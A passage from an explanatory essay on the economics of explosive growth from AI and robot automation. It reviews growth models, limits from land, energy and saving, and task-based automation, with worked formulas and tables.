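The feedback loop from technology to output and back to research may have existed before. For most of history, more food meant more children survived. A larger population had more ideas, which improved technology and so produced more food. If population is proportional to output, people take the place of machines in the formulas above, and growth can accelerate in the same way.

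Michael Kremer developed this explanation in 1993. He compared five regions that had been isolated from each other for thousands of years and, as Davidson reports, found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Two random rankings of five regions have a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly. But Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could explain part of the ranking even if population had no effect.

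David Roodman (2020) fitted a model of this type to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In his data, growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Extending the curve gives infinite output by 2047. The model's median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065.

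Growth has not followed this curve since the early twentieth century. Davidson attributes this to the loop breaking around 1880, when families in industrial countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. More output then made people richer instead of increasing the population. Robots would restore the loop, since a richer economy could build more of them. Davidson therefore treats the past century's slow growth as a result of human behavior that would not apply to machines.

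Research may instead have become so much harder in the twentieth century that growth would have stopped accelerating even if the population had kept rising with output. Davidson found this less likely. In several models, growth would have kept accelerating with such a population, despite the observed decline in research productivity. This supports the parallel, but it relies on the same kind of model whose historical accuracy is in question.

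### How much the historical record supports

Figures for world output as far back as 5000 BCE are rough estimates, so they can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped. Many economic historians favor a jump around the Industrial Revolution, with little acceleration before or after. Ben Garfinkel proposed a slower version in which one change took several centuries, which would also fit the rise in growth between 1500 and 1900. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was much faster than Roodman's own model predicts, which gives this view some support.

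If growth rose in one or two jumps, there is no steady trend to extrapolate, so we can infer little from the past about whether growth will rise again. The past doesn't rule out another jump.

Comparing growth rates by their ratio is also unreliable, because the ratio depends heavily on the starting rate. A rise from 0.3 to 3 percent is tenfold, which makes 30 percent look like the next step. If the starting rate were 0.03 percent, the rise would be a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would suggest 300 percent next. It's safer to say that growth has risen by about three percentage points. Going from 3 to 30 percent would be a rise of 27 points, which is unlike anything in the record.

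However, Hanson's reply to Caplan applies here too. Someone in 1600 could have dismissed 3 percent growth for the same reason. How long the growth lasts also matters. Ten years at 30 percent increase output 14-fold, as much as 89 years at 3 percent. Twenty-five years at 30 percent increase it 700-fold, which would require repeatedly replacing most equipment and infrastructure before they wore out.

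Davidson cites a survey in which economists expected output per person to grow about 2 percent a year until 2100, and all of them thought growth was at least 90 percent likely to stay below 5 percent. The survey gave them data on the twentieth century but nothing about earlier acceleration or AI, so it's unclear how much they had considered explosive growth. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century above 10 percent. He based this on a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and a chance of more than one third that explosive growth follows if it does.

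### Which kinds of model predict explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed several families of growth models and found that explosive growth is a common result when AI can replace workers at a realistic cost. The mechanism differs between families.

| Type of model | What makes growth fast | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|
| Research improves technology | Better technology pays for more machines, which do more research | Yes, if λ/β exceeds 1 − a |
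| Technology stays constant | AI workers are cheap to build | No, growth is fast but steady |
| AI takes over most tasks quickly | Output rises to a much higher level | Only during the transition |

In their model with constant technology, labor has an exponent of 0.7 and people can buy AI workers with savings. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the cost of one AI worker is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

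where s is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 25 percent, the limit is about $20,700. The earlier robot-price table gave about $16,000, also counting depreciation, which Erdil and Besiroglu leave out. Their own estimate is about $15,000 for enough computing to match a human brain, so a saving rate of 20 percent would be enough. If the brain needs ten times as much computing, people would have to save all their output. The price of computing has been falling, which makes the result more likely over time, but robot bodies would add to the cost.

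In the third type of model, AI can greatly increase growth even if people keep some tasks. If AI becomes almost infinitely productive at 90 percent of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. If that increase took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30 percent a year over that period and then fall again.

Erdil and Besiroglu treat the agreement between models as evidence for explosive growth, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. But all of these models, like the estimates in the previous section, assume that AI can do most or all of the work people do, and most of the fast growth comes from this assumption. The models' agreement shows only that the result doesn't depend on one particular theory of technology.

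They also raise another objection. When a country's population doubles, it can double its output by building more of the same houses and restaurants for the new people. If the number of AI workers doubles instead, the same people have to consume twice as much, which may require new or better products that research has to invent. They answer, much as Binder does, that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people would already increase output by orders of magnitude. But much of what the very rich buy, such as land in the best locations, is scarce.

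### Feedback between research fields

The condition above treats technology as a single quantity, but better chips speed up software research and better software helps design chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these connections. The model has a technological loop, in which research fields improve each other, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

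Weak loops can add up. Suppose that 1 percent more AI research eventually makes software 0.8 percent more efficient (the figures are illustrative and don't come from the paper). The same chips can then run 0.8 percent more AI researchers, who improve software by another 0.64 percent, and so on. As with Hanson's multiplier, each round adds less than the one before, and progress doesn't accelerate.

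If AI also does 5 percent of chip research, where λ/β is 5 and human and machine work combine in Cobb-Douglas form, better chips add 5 percent of 5, or 0.25, to each round. Having AI do 5 percent of all other research adds about 0.025 through higher output and more investment. The total is then 0.8 + 0.25 + 0.025, or about 1.075. Because this is above 1, each round is larger than the last and growth accelerates, even though no single loop could sustain the acceleration.

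In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if task automation advances fast enough, but the result depends heavily on that condition. In the calculation above, a λ/β of 2 for chips instead of 5 would lower the total to 0.925, and growth would no longer accelerate.

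The current strength of the loop is also uncertain. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) introduces simple models, by nine economists, of how AI may speed up AI research. METR assesses risks from advanced AI and wants to know whether progress in AI capabilities will accelerate. The rapid progress of the past five years doesn't answer this by itself, because larger budgets and more human researchers could also have produced it. The formulas depend on how much additional progress AI itself contributes.

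Trammell and Korinek point out that if a growth explosion starts in AI research, output might barely change until research is almost fully automated. Ordinary growth today is therefore weak evidence against an explosion, though it isn't evidence for one either.

### What infinite output means

Critics object that these models predict infinite output. Davidson replies that every model applies only within limits, and that a model can be useful within them. How useful these models are depends on which limit growth reaches first.

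In the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, which starts at 3 percent, the formula gives infinite output after about 33 years. If physical limits stopped output at 100 times its original level, growth would still peak at 300 percent a few months before that date. Only a ceiling below ten times the original output would prevent explosive growth.

Limits on speed, such as construction delays, would matter long before the economy ran out of materials. These delays slow a fast-growing economy the most, so growth would fall below the formula's prediction and might level off instead of continuing to rise.

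The date when output becomes infinite is not a forecast, because a small error in the starting growth rate or in how strongly growth responds to output can shift it by decades. If growth in the example started at 2 percent instead of 3, the date would move from 33 years away to 50.

Growth can be explosive without output ever becoming infinite. In the AK example at the start of this section, output grows 56-fold in ten years and is finite at every date. An economist who objects only to infinite output therefore has no reason to reject the result over that period.

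## Land, energy and saving as limits on robot growth

In the AK model, investment can increase every input to production. But land is a fixed factor, meaning that people can't make more of it by investing. Once robots do all the work, land might still limit output even though labor no longer does.

### Growth with a fixed amount of land

Trammell and Korinek add land to the robot economy in Cobb-Douglas form:

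Y = A × K^(1 − v) × Z^v

K is now equipment and robots together, Z is land, and v is both land's exponent and the fraction of income that landowners receive. A is the general level of technology. The formula omits human workers because they are such a small part of the total.

This is the Solow model with land in the place of labor. Since Z never changes, output growth is

g = growth of A + (1 − v) × growth of K

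In the long run, capital grows as fast as output, so growth of K is also g. Solving for g gives

g = growth of A / v

Growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the combined exponent on the inputs that investment cannot increase. Without robots and with a constant population, those inputs are labor and land, which together have an exponent of about two thirds, so technological progress of 1 percent a year gives growth of 1.5 percent. With robots, land is the only such input left. The same progress then gives growth of 20 percent a year if land's share is 5 percent, 10 percent if it is 10 percent, and 5 percent if it is 20 percent. At this rate of progress, explosive growth requires a land share below about 4 percent.

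The gap between Hanson's combined exponents and one limits growth in the same way.

When land is added to the AK model, saving more no longer raises long-run growth, and growth eventually stops without technological progress. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a blog post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the AK model a "knife edge" because diminishing returns set in if capital's exponent is even slightly below one.

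That is true, but they can set in very slowly. With $30,000 robots, a saving rate of 25 percent and constant technology, capital in the earlier robot economy grew by 15.5 percent a year. Adding land to that economy gives:

| Land share | Long-run growth with 1% technological progress | Growth of capital before its rate halves, with constant technology | Time until the rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
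| 5% | 20% | 13,000-fold | 87 years |
| 10% | 10% | 115-fold | 44 years |
| 20% | 5% | 11-fold | 22 years |

An exponent of 0.95 behaves almost like an exponent of one for decades. The blog post also favors the view that technology improves by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If that amount is 1 percent of today's level, after a century technology will be growing by 0.5 percent a year. With a land share of 5 percent, the formula then gives 10 percent growth instead of 20.

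Automated research weakens the land limit further. By the condition in the previous section, growth is hyperbolic if λ/β exceeds one minus capital's exponent. With land in the model, that difference equals land's share, v. The estimated λ/β is one third, so land's share would have to be more than a third to prevent hyperbolic growth.

Land does more harm to wages than to growth. Trammell and Korinek find that if robots are perfect substitutes for workers, the wage stagnates in the long run even when technology makes people and machines equally more productive. This happens because the wage moves with the return on capital, and savers add capital until that return falls to the level they require. If technology improves only machines, wages rise only when the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is below 1/v, where v is the land share. That threshold is 20 with a land share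 of 5 percent and 5 with a share of 20 percent.

### When machines can't make up for a scarce resource

Cobb-Douglas assumes an elasticity of one between land and capital, so enough machines can always make up for a shortage of land. If they are gross complements, there is a limit to this. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a resource share that starts at 5 percent, the CES formula becomes

output multiple = 1 / (0.95/x + 0.05)

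where x is again capital as a multiple of its starting amount.

| Capital | Output, elasticity of 1 | Output, elasticity of 0.5 | Resource share, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.93 times | 1.90 times | 10% |
| 10 times | 8.9 times | 6.9 times | 34% |
| 100 times | 79 times | 17 times | 84% |
| 1,000 times | 708 times | 19.6 times | 98% |

Output can never exceed 20 times its starting level. This ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. It is 2.7 times the starting level at an elasticity of 0.25 and 160,000 times at 0.8. Only finding more of the resource or using it more efficiently can raise the ceiling. If efficiency improves by 2 percent a year, long-run growth falls to 2 percent, no matter how fast machines can copy themselves. Owners of the resource eventually receive nearly all income.

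Trammell and Korinek consider a hard limit of this kind unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income and this share isn't noticeably rising. But both economies in the table start with a share of 5 percent, and their output is almost the same after capital doubles. A small share shows that a resource is plentiful now, but it doesn't show that machines could replace the resource if it became scarce.

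A stable resource share of income is also not enough to tell whether resources would limit robot growth. If resources and capital are gross complements, the share stays constant as long as discoveries and better efficiency increase the effective supply of resources as fast as output. That supply only has to grow by 3 percent a year in an economy growing by 3 percent, but it would have to grow by 30 percent a year in a robot economy growing by 30 percent.

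A more informative test would be whether a resource's share of income rises when the resource becomes scarce, as it does with gross complements. The answer probably depends on how long companies have to adjust. They can't do much about an expensive fuel within a year, but over twenty years they can replace most of the equipment that burns it. An economy that doubles every year or two would have less time to adapt to each shortage.

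Trammell and Korinek use Cobb-Douglas as a middle case. They think it would be optimistic to assume that resources don't slow growth at all in the long run, as is the case with gross substitutes. Their growth rate of 20 percent a year therefore depends on an assumed elasticity as well as a measured share.

### How far away the energy limit is

People use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface, according to Trammell and Korinek. Energy use could therefore double about 12 times before it matched all of that sunlight. The next table shows how long this would take if energy use grew as fast as output, at continuously compounded rates:

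| Growth rate | 1% of sunlight (5.6 doublings) | 10% of sunlight (9 doublings) | All sunlight (12.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 130 years | 207 years | 284 years |
| 10% | 39 years | 62 years | 85 years |
| 30% | 13 years | 21 years | 28 years |
| 100% | 4 years | 6 years | 9 years |

Output can therefore grow a great deal before it reaches the limit, but a fast-growing economy may reach it soon. The limit doesn't rule out explosive growth, but such growth couldn't last a century on this planet unless output needed far less energy. Ordinary efficiency gains wouldn't delay the limit much under explosive growth. If each unit of output took 1 percent less energy every year, an economy growing by 3 percent a year would reach the last column after 426 years instead of 284, while one growing by 30 percent would reach it only one year later than it otherwise would.

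Practical limits would come earlier. Solar panels that turn a fifth of sunlight into electricity would have to cover 5 percent of the earth's surface to supply energy equal to 1 percent of its sunlight. That area equals about a sixth of all land, though some panels could float at sea. With 3 percent growth, governments would have 130 years to settle where to put the panels, compared with 13 years at 30 percent growth. Nuclear power would need much less space, but nearly all the energy would still end up as heat.

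The supply of metals also depends partly on energy. Trammell and Korinek point out that the rare-earth metals used in electronics exist in low concentrations throughout the earth's crust, so they shouldn't limit growth permanently as long as there is energy to mine and refine them.

Some critics expect resources to become a problem sooner. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says the kinds of resources in use now can't support 30 times as much GDP. A 30-fold increase takes about a century at 3.5 percent growth, but only 11 years at a continuous 30 percent. Morris concludes that profound changes would be necessary, but not that growth has to stop. The physical limit on energy could still be distant, because his point is about today's methods.

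The foundation's own objection is mainly about diminishing returns and institutions. It expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but doubts that growth could stay at 30 percent a year. Defenders of fast growth cite China, which grew about 10 percent a year for a long time. The foundation answers that China started from a much lower level, and that today's property rights and regulations couldn't survive growth at the rates these models predict.

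The post has no figures for how much growth institutions could handle or when materials would run short, so it provides no basis for replacing the 30 percent figure with another. But it addresses the right question, because the claim about robots is about how quickly an economy can grow. Courts, planning offices and elections affect that speed, while physical limits determine how large the economy can become.

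### Why high returns usually keep people investing

Someone also has to pay for the machines. With $30,000 robots and no land limit, capital can keep growing only if people save more than 6 percent of output, and explosive growth requires saving 38 percent. The models in earlier sections mostly assumed a saving rate. Economists can instead derive it from how people weigh present against future consumption, using the Euler equation:

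c₀^(−η) = e^(−ρt) × R × c_t^(−η)

Here c₀ is a person's consumption now and c_t is consumption t years from now. R is what a dollar invested today will be worth in t years, and ρ is the discount rate. The term c^(−η) is the value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes c. If η is 2, a person who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar a quarter as much.

The left side is the value of spending a dollar today, and the right side is the value of investing it and spending the proceeds later. If the right side is larger, people save more. This lowers consumption now and raises it later until the two sides are equal. With a constant yearly return I after depreciation, the equation becomes the formula that Binder used for saving:

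growth of consumption = (I − ρ) / η

In an AK economy, I is A − d, and consumption, capital and output all grow at this rate. To find the saving rate, set this growth rate equal to s × A − d and solve for s. With a discount rate of 2 percent and depreciation of 5 percent:

| η | Saving rate, A of 0.82 | Growth, A of 0.82 | Saving rate, A of 1.64 | Growth, A of 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 75% | 99% | 157% |
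| 2 | 52% | 38% | 51% | 79% |
| 5 | 24% | 15% | 22% | 31% |
| 10 | 15% | 8% | 13% | 16% |

A higher return has two opposite effects on saving. Each dollar saved earns more, which encourages people to save, but people also expect to be richer later, so they have less need to save. In the table, the saving rate hardly changes when A doubles, so growth roughly doubles. As A rises further, the saving rate approaches 1/η, so it never falls to zero.

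Trammell and Korinek prove more generally that if A keeps rising and η is constant or has an upper limit, people won't reduce their saving fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. The exception is when η rises without limit, and quickly enough, as people get richer, because they then care so little about additional consumption that even enormous returns don't persuade them to wait for it.

Growth still depends heavily on η. In the table, growth is 38 percent when η is 2 and 15 percent when η is 5.

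### When robots take income away from savers

The Euler equation in this form describes people who plan as if they or their heirs will live forever. In an overlapping-generations model, people work when they are young, live off their savings when they are old, and leave nothing to their heirs. All new investment then comes from young people's wages. If robots lower those wages, there may be less money to build robots.

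Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, use such a model. Machines replace young, unskilled workers perfectly but make older, skilled workers more productive. Young people always save half their wages, whatever the return, and invest the money in machines and in their own skills. In one example, machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive:

| | Before | First generation | Second generation | Third generation onward |
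|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Stock of machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 27.72 | 22.66 |

Output almost triples at first because the better machines work with everything people have already saved. The old receive most of the gain and spend it. The young earn half as much as before, so they save half as much, and the next generation has fewer machines and skills to work with. In the end, output is 25 percent higher than at the start, but people are worse off over their lifetimes.

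This happens only because all saving comes out of wages. Machines and skills can both grow through investment, so the technology would support endless growth. If people saved half of all income instead of half of wages, the stock of machines and skills could eventually grow about tenfold each generation. Sachs and Kotlikoff also find a remedy, in which the government takes some of the machines from the generation that gets the windfall, keeps them in operation and gives the profits to the young. The stock of machines then settles at 2.15 instead of 0.57, and every generation is better off than before the machines improved.

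Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, show that growth also doesn't last in an economy where robots can produce goods without human labor. Robot output is proportional to the number of robots, as in the AK model, but each generation's capital is a fixed fraction of the previous generation's wages. Those wages depend on how productive robots are, not on how many there are, so capital stays constant.

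Better robots draw investment away from the machines that workers use. With a capital share of one third in the firms that employ people, doubling robot productivity lowers wages by 29 percent, and saving falls by the same fraction. Future generations are worse off if young people save less than half their wages. Sachs and colleagues also consider an economy where people make some goods that robots can't. Small improvements in robots may still lower well-being there, but beyond some threshold the economy may grow forever. Demand for human-made goods can then raise wages and saving.

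In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) dispute the assumption that wage earners do all the saving, since many American workers spend everything they earn. In their model, workers save nothing and capitalists do all the investing, so robots shift income toward the people who save. If robots are perfect substitutes for workers, growth never stops, and it follows the Euler equation.

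However, growth that never stops can still be slow. In their example, η is 2, the discount rate is 6 percent and robots become about two thirds more productive than at the level where growth is zero. If adjusting the capital stock cost nothing, their formula would give growth of about 2 percent a year. Explosive growth would require robots about 15 times as productive as at that zero-growth level. Wages end up 13 percent lower in the example, even though capitalists' income grows without limit.

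If the elasticity of substitution is 2.5 and robots become three times as productive, growth eventually ends. In the long run, output rises by 71 percent and wages by 24 percent, although wages stay below their original level for the first 20 years. Most of the output gain comes from investment in ordinary capital. If the stock of ordinary capital stayed constant, output would rise by only 21 percent and wages would fall by 11 percent.

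Both assumptions about saving are extreme, but the one in Berg and colleagues' model is closer to the evidence. Trammell and Korinek cite Berg and colleagues' finding that people who live mostly on wages save a smaller share of their income than people who live mostly on capital. As the labor share approaches zero, workers' saving matters less anyway, and growth depends on how much of their profits the owners of machines reinvest. In the economy with $30,000 robots, the 6 and 38 percent thresholds would then apply only to the owners' saving.

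### When automation can pay for itself

Workers' savings may still be important during the transition, while they earn a large part of income. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation no longer needs this money. They call that point breakaway. The economy reaches it when

s_K × Y_K + s_R × Y_R ≥ cost of maintaining and extending automation

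Y_K is income from ordinary capital, and Y_R is income from machines that do people's work. Owners save a fraction s_K of the first and s_R of the second. The cost includes replacing worn-out capital and machines, maintaining the AI tools that help workers, and automating more tasks.

Edhan and Hellman show that automation can increase the saving that finances it, even when it lowers output, because it moves income from workers to the owners of machines. To illustrate with figures that aren't from the paper, suppose output is 100, of which ordinary capital earns 33 and machine workers earn 20. If the owners save 30 percent of that income, they provide 15.9. If maintaining and extending automation costs 17, workers' savings have to cover the remaining 1.1. Now suppose further automation raises machine workers' income to 30, while output falls to 98 and ordinary capital's income to 32.3. Owners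 then save 18.7, which covers the cost if it is still 17.

Breakaway can also be temporary. It lasts only if the gap between owners' savings and the cost of extending automation never shrinks while the economy is on the boundary. In the simplest case, with constant stocks of capital, machine workers and AI tools, each extension of automation must add at least as much to owners' savings as it adds to the cost of the next one. Automating one more percent of all tasks costs five times as much when 90 percent are already automated as when 50 percent are. This rising cost can end breakaway shortly before full automation, unless the pace that owners need to maintain slows as fewer tasks remain.

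The condition treats financing separately from technology. An economy can automate nearly all its work and still depend on workers' savings if the owners of machines spend their profits, as the old do in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model. It can also reach breakaway while people still do many tasks. Edhan and Hellman assume fixed saving rates and a required pace of automation, and they don't estimate when a real economy would reach breakaway. The condition doesn't determine a growth rate either, and an economy can meet a slow required pace while output hardly grows.

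## What changes when some tasks still need people

Most of the models so far treat labor as a single input, which machines either can or can't replace. In practice, machines take over work one task at a time. A bakery may own a mixing machine and still need people to shape the loaves and serve customers. Joseph Zeira (1998) and later Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2018) therefore divided production into many tasks, only some of which machines can do. Growth then depends on how much the tasks left to people hold back the rest of production.

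### Dividing work into tasks

In the simplest version of Zeira's model, tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula, and capital's exponent equals the share of tasks that machines do. If that share rises from one third to two thirds, the long-run growth of output per person doubles, for example from 1.5 to 3 percent a year when general technology improves by 1 percent. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, point out that this prediction doesn't fit the historical record. Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, but growth and the capital share were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that people may invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues offer another explanation, in which tasks are gross complements.

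Their formula takes only a few steps. Suppose production consists of many equally important tasks, and people still have to do a share h of them. In every other task, one unit of capital does as much as one person, so K is the number of "machine workers". If machines are plentiful, it would be a waste to have people do what machines can do. All L workers therefore move to the human tasks, which puts L/h workers on each, while each automated task gets K/(1 − h) machines. The CES formula then combines the tasks:

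Y = [ (1 − h) × (K/(1 − h))^r + h × (L/h)^r ]^(1/r)

With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, r is −1, and this becomes

Y = 1 / [ (1 − h)²/K + h²/L ]

Machines and people are perfect substitutes within an automated task, since either can do it, but they are complements across tasks. For example, a mixing machine replaces the person who mixed the dough. The bakery then has more dough for each baker to shape, which makes an additional baker more valuable.

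Aghion and colleagues find it surprising that automation in this model has the same effect as making workers more productive and shrinking the capital stock. When h halves, the same people concentrate on half as many tasks, while the same machines must cover more tasks.

### The ceiling on output

If the number of machines grows without limit, the first term in the formula disappears and output approaches

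Y = L / h²

The next table applies the formula to an economy in which output is 1 per person when people do every task.

| Machine workers per person | 50% automated | 90% automated | 99% automated | 100% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 | 1,001 |
| 100,000 | 4.0 | 99.9 | 9,107 | 100,001 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | Unlimited |

The square comes from two effects. When people do only a tenth of tasks, each of those tasks has ten times as many workers. The other tasks are also done in such abundance that they partly make up for the scarce ones, which raises output another tenfold. At an elasticity of zero, abundant tasks can't make up for scarce ones, so the ceiling is only L/h. Binder used this case when he argued that production could grow 20-fold if people still had to do one task in 20. With an elasticity of 0.5, production could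 grow 400-fold.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) derives the limit on output for any elasticity below one. In the notation here, the limit is L divided by h to the power of 1/(1 − elasticity). With 90 percent of tasks automated, it is 18 times L at an elasticity of 0.2 and 100,000 times L at 0.8. Knowing what share of work will stay human is therefore little help in estimating the limit without also knowing the elasticity.

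Automating the last 1 percent of tasks adds little to output until capital is very abundant, but the gain becomes enormous as capital grows without limit. It raises output by 8 percent with 1,000 machine workers per person and elevenfold with 100,000.

In the first section's worked example, an economy with an elasticity of 0.5 could never produce more than $150,000 per worker, however many machines it had. That limit applies only if machines never take on new tasks. If they took over half of the tasks left to people, the limit would rise to $600,000.

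### How fast the human share has to shrink

Incomplete automation limits output at any given moment, but growth can continue as long as the limit keeps rising. Since the ceiling is L/h², it grows twice as fast as h shrinks. With a constant number of workers, growth of 2 percent a year requires h to shrink by 1 percent a year, and growth of 30 percent requires 15 percent. Starting with people doing half of all tasks, and with continuous rates, the share left to people would be:

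| Years | Share left, 2% growth | Share left, 30% growth | Rise in the ceiling, 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | none |
| 10 | 45% | 11% | 20-fold |
| 20 | 41% | 2.5% | 400-fold |
| 30 | 37% | 0.6% | 8,100-fold |
| 50 | 30% | 0.03% | 3.3-million-fold |

Growth can therefore be explosive for 20 years while people still do one task in 40. If automation stopped at that point, growth would soon stop too, except for any that came from better technology or a larger workforce.

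Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Output grows steadily at about 2 percent. Labor's income share stays at around two thirds even as the share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero, because automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on the rest. Two centuries of automation could have left growth and the labor share roughly unchanged in the same way. But if automation is too fast relative to investment, the capital share approaches one and the economy becomes the AK model.

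### Weak links

Aghion and colleagues describe this kind of production as having weak links, which are tasks whose low output limits total output however much of the other tasks is done. They connect it to economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly take up a growing share. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

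Their example is computing, where machines in 2016 could calculate about 100 billion times as fast as those of the Second World War, but economic growth did not accelerate. Jones (2026) makes a similar comparison in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate. He thinks it is quite possible that growth will accelerate, but only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

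By the formula, if an input receives 2 percent of income and the elasticity is 0.5, making it free and unlimited raises output by only 2 percent. The history of computing is therefore good evidence that improving machines at work they already do has limited effects, but it is weaker evidence about letting them do new tasks, which raises the limit on output.

Physical limits can also create weak links. Aghion and colleagues note that the laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient power plants can become, and no amount of intelligence changes that. But if machines can build and run power plants, an economy can still get more power by building more of them. Aghion and colleagues accept that the AK model may apply if machines can do all the remaining tasks cheaply. A slow-improving task therefore stops capital-driven growth only if adding machines can't increase its output, as with work that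 only people can do or a resource in fixed supply.

### What Hanson's elasticity of one does

In Hanson's model with a range of jobs, computers take over one job after another, as machines do here. Hanson describes the jobs as strong complements because doing one well makes the others more valuable. But he combines them by adding their logarithms, which sets the elasticity of substitution between jobs at one, so enough machine work can always make up for a shortage of human work.

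For example, with 1,000 machine workers per person and 90 percent of tasks automated, output is 93 at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 690 at an elasticity of one. With a hundred times as many machines, output would rise to just below 100 at an elasticity of 0.5 and to 44,000 at an elasticity of one.

The effect on his growth rates is even larger. If jobs that only people can do keep a fifth of labor's original exponent, Hanson's growth rate falls from 45 to 31 percent a year. Now suppose the elasticity is below one and people keep any fixed share of jobs. In the long run, the combined output of all jobs can grow only as fast as the population, at 1.5 percent. With his other values unchanged, growth is

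g = 1 + 0.50 × g + 0.27 × 1.5

or 2.8 percent a year. This is less than the 4.3 percent his economy grows without machine workers, because falling computer prices no longer add anything once human jobs are the bottleneck.

The long-run growth rate is the same whether people keep a fifth of jobs or a hundredth, but output grows more before reaching that rate if they keep fewer. At an elasticity of 0.5, automation eventually raises output about sixfold if people keep a fifth of jobs and about 145-fold if they keep a hundredth, compared with people doing every job. A 145-fold increase is enough for more than 16 years of growth at 30 percent. Hanson's rapid growth therefore still lasts a long time if machines can do nearly all jobs, but with a fixed share of human jobs, growth can stay at 31 percent permanently only if the elasticity is at least one.

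### When automation outruns capital

The ceiling matters only if there are enough machines to reach it. In the first table, an economy with ten machine workers per person gains nothing from being able to automate 99 percent of tasks instead of 91 percent, because it has too few machines for all the tasks they could do. People keep doing some of those tasks, and output is K + L.

Korinek and Suh show that this point comes when the share of tasks open to machines exceeds K/(K + L). From then on, an extra machine and an extra person add the same amount to output, so the wage falls to the return on a machine. This happens however strongly tasks complement each other, and even though people remain essential for some of them, because there are more people than those tasks need.

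With ten machine workers per person and an elasticity of 0.5, the wage rises to 4.7 times its original level by the time machines can do 70 percent of tasks, then falls back to its original level at 91 percent. In Korinek and Suh's own example, with an elasticity of 0.2, the wage keeps rising until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks and then drops by about 85 percent.

The drop in wages is temporary if capital catches up. Korinek and Suh therefore treat the transition as a race between automation and investment. In their model, each unit of capital can produce at most half a unit of output a year, 10 percent of capital wears out, the discount rate is 4 percent and η is 2. By the saving formula in the previous section, capital can then grow by at most 18 percent a year in the long run. Their formulas give the following long-run results with an elasticity of 0.5:

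| Remaining tasks automated each year | Output growth | Wage growth | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 8% | 16% | 16% | 7% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | approaches zero |
| 15% | 18% | 6% | approaches zero |
| 20% | 18% | none | approaches zero |

When automation proceeds at up to 9 percent a year, it is the bottleneck, so automating faster raises both output growth and wage growth. Above that rate, capital is the bottleneck, and faster automation only lowers wage growth. Above 18 percent, the wage falls to the machine level and stays there. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow more slowly than output, so Korinek and Suh can't be right that the labor share approaches one.

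They also simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. In both cases growth settles at 18 percent a year, compared with 2 percent when machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks annually. In the five-year case, wages collapse after about three years. A third simulation combines rapid automation of many tasks with a long tail of harder ones. Wages also collapse in this case, but they start growing again around year nine, once there are enough machines to make people relatively scarce.

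The 18 percent growth rate results from the values chosen for saving and the productivity of capital. For growth to reach 30 percent, each unit of capital would have to produce about 0.74 units a year instead of 0.5.

Workers fare worse when production also depends on an input in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh give minerals a 10 percent share of output, investment eventually stops while automation continues. Even if only 1 percent of the remaining tasks are automated each year, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years people are no longer scarcer than machines.

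### When machines learn from the work itself

So far, the speed of automation has been an assumption. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, instead make it depend on data. In their model, doing a task produces data, which make machines better at that task and sometimes at related ones. Machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people. Data never wear out, so machines keep improving.

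If the capital stock is fixed, automation is slow in the long run. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time instead of by a constant percentage each year. Suppose this share falls to a tenth after ten years and a hundredth after a hundred. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on output then grows by 20 percent a year in year 10 but only 2 percent in year 100.

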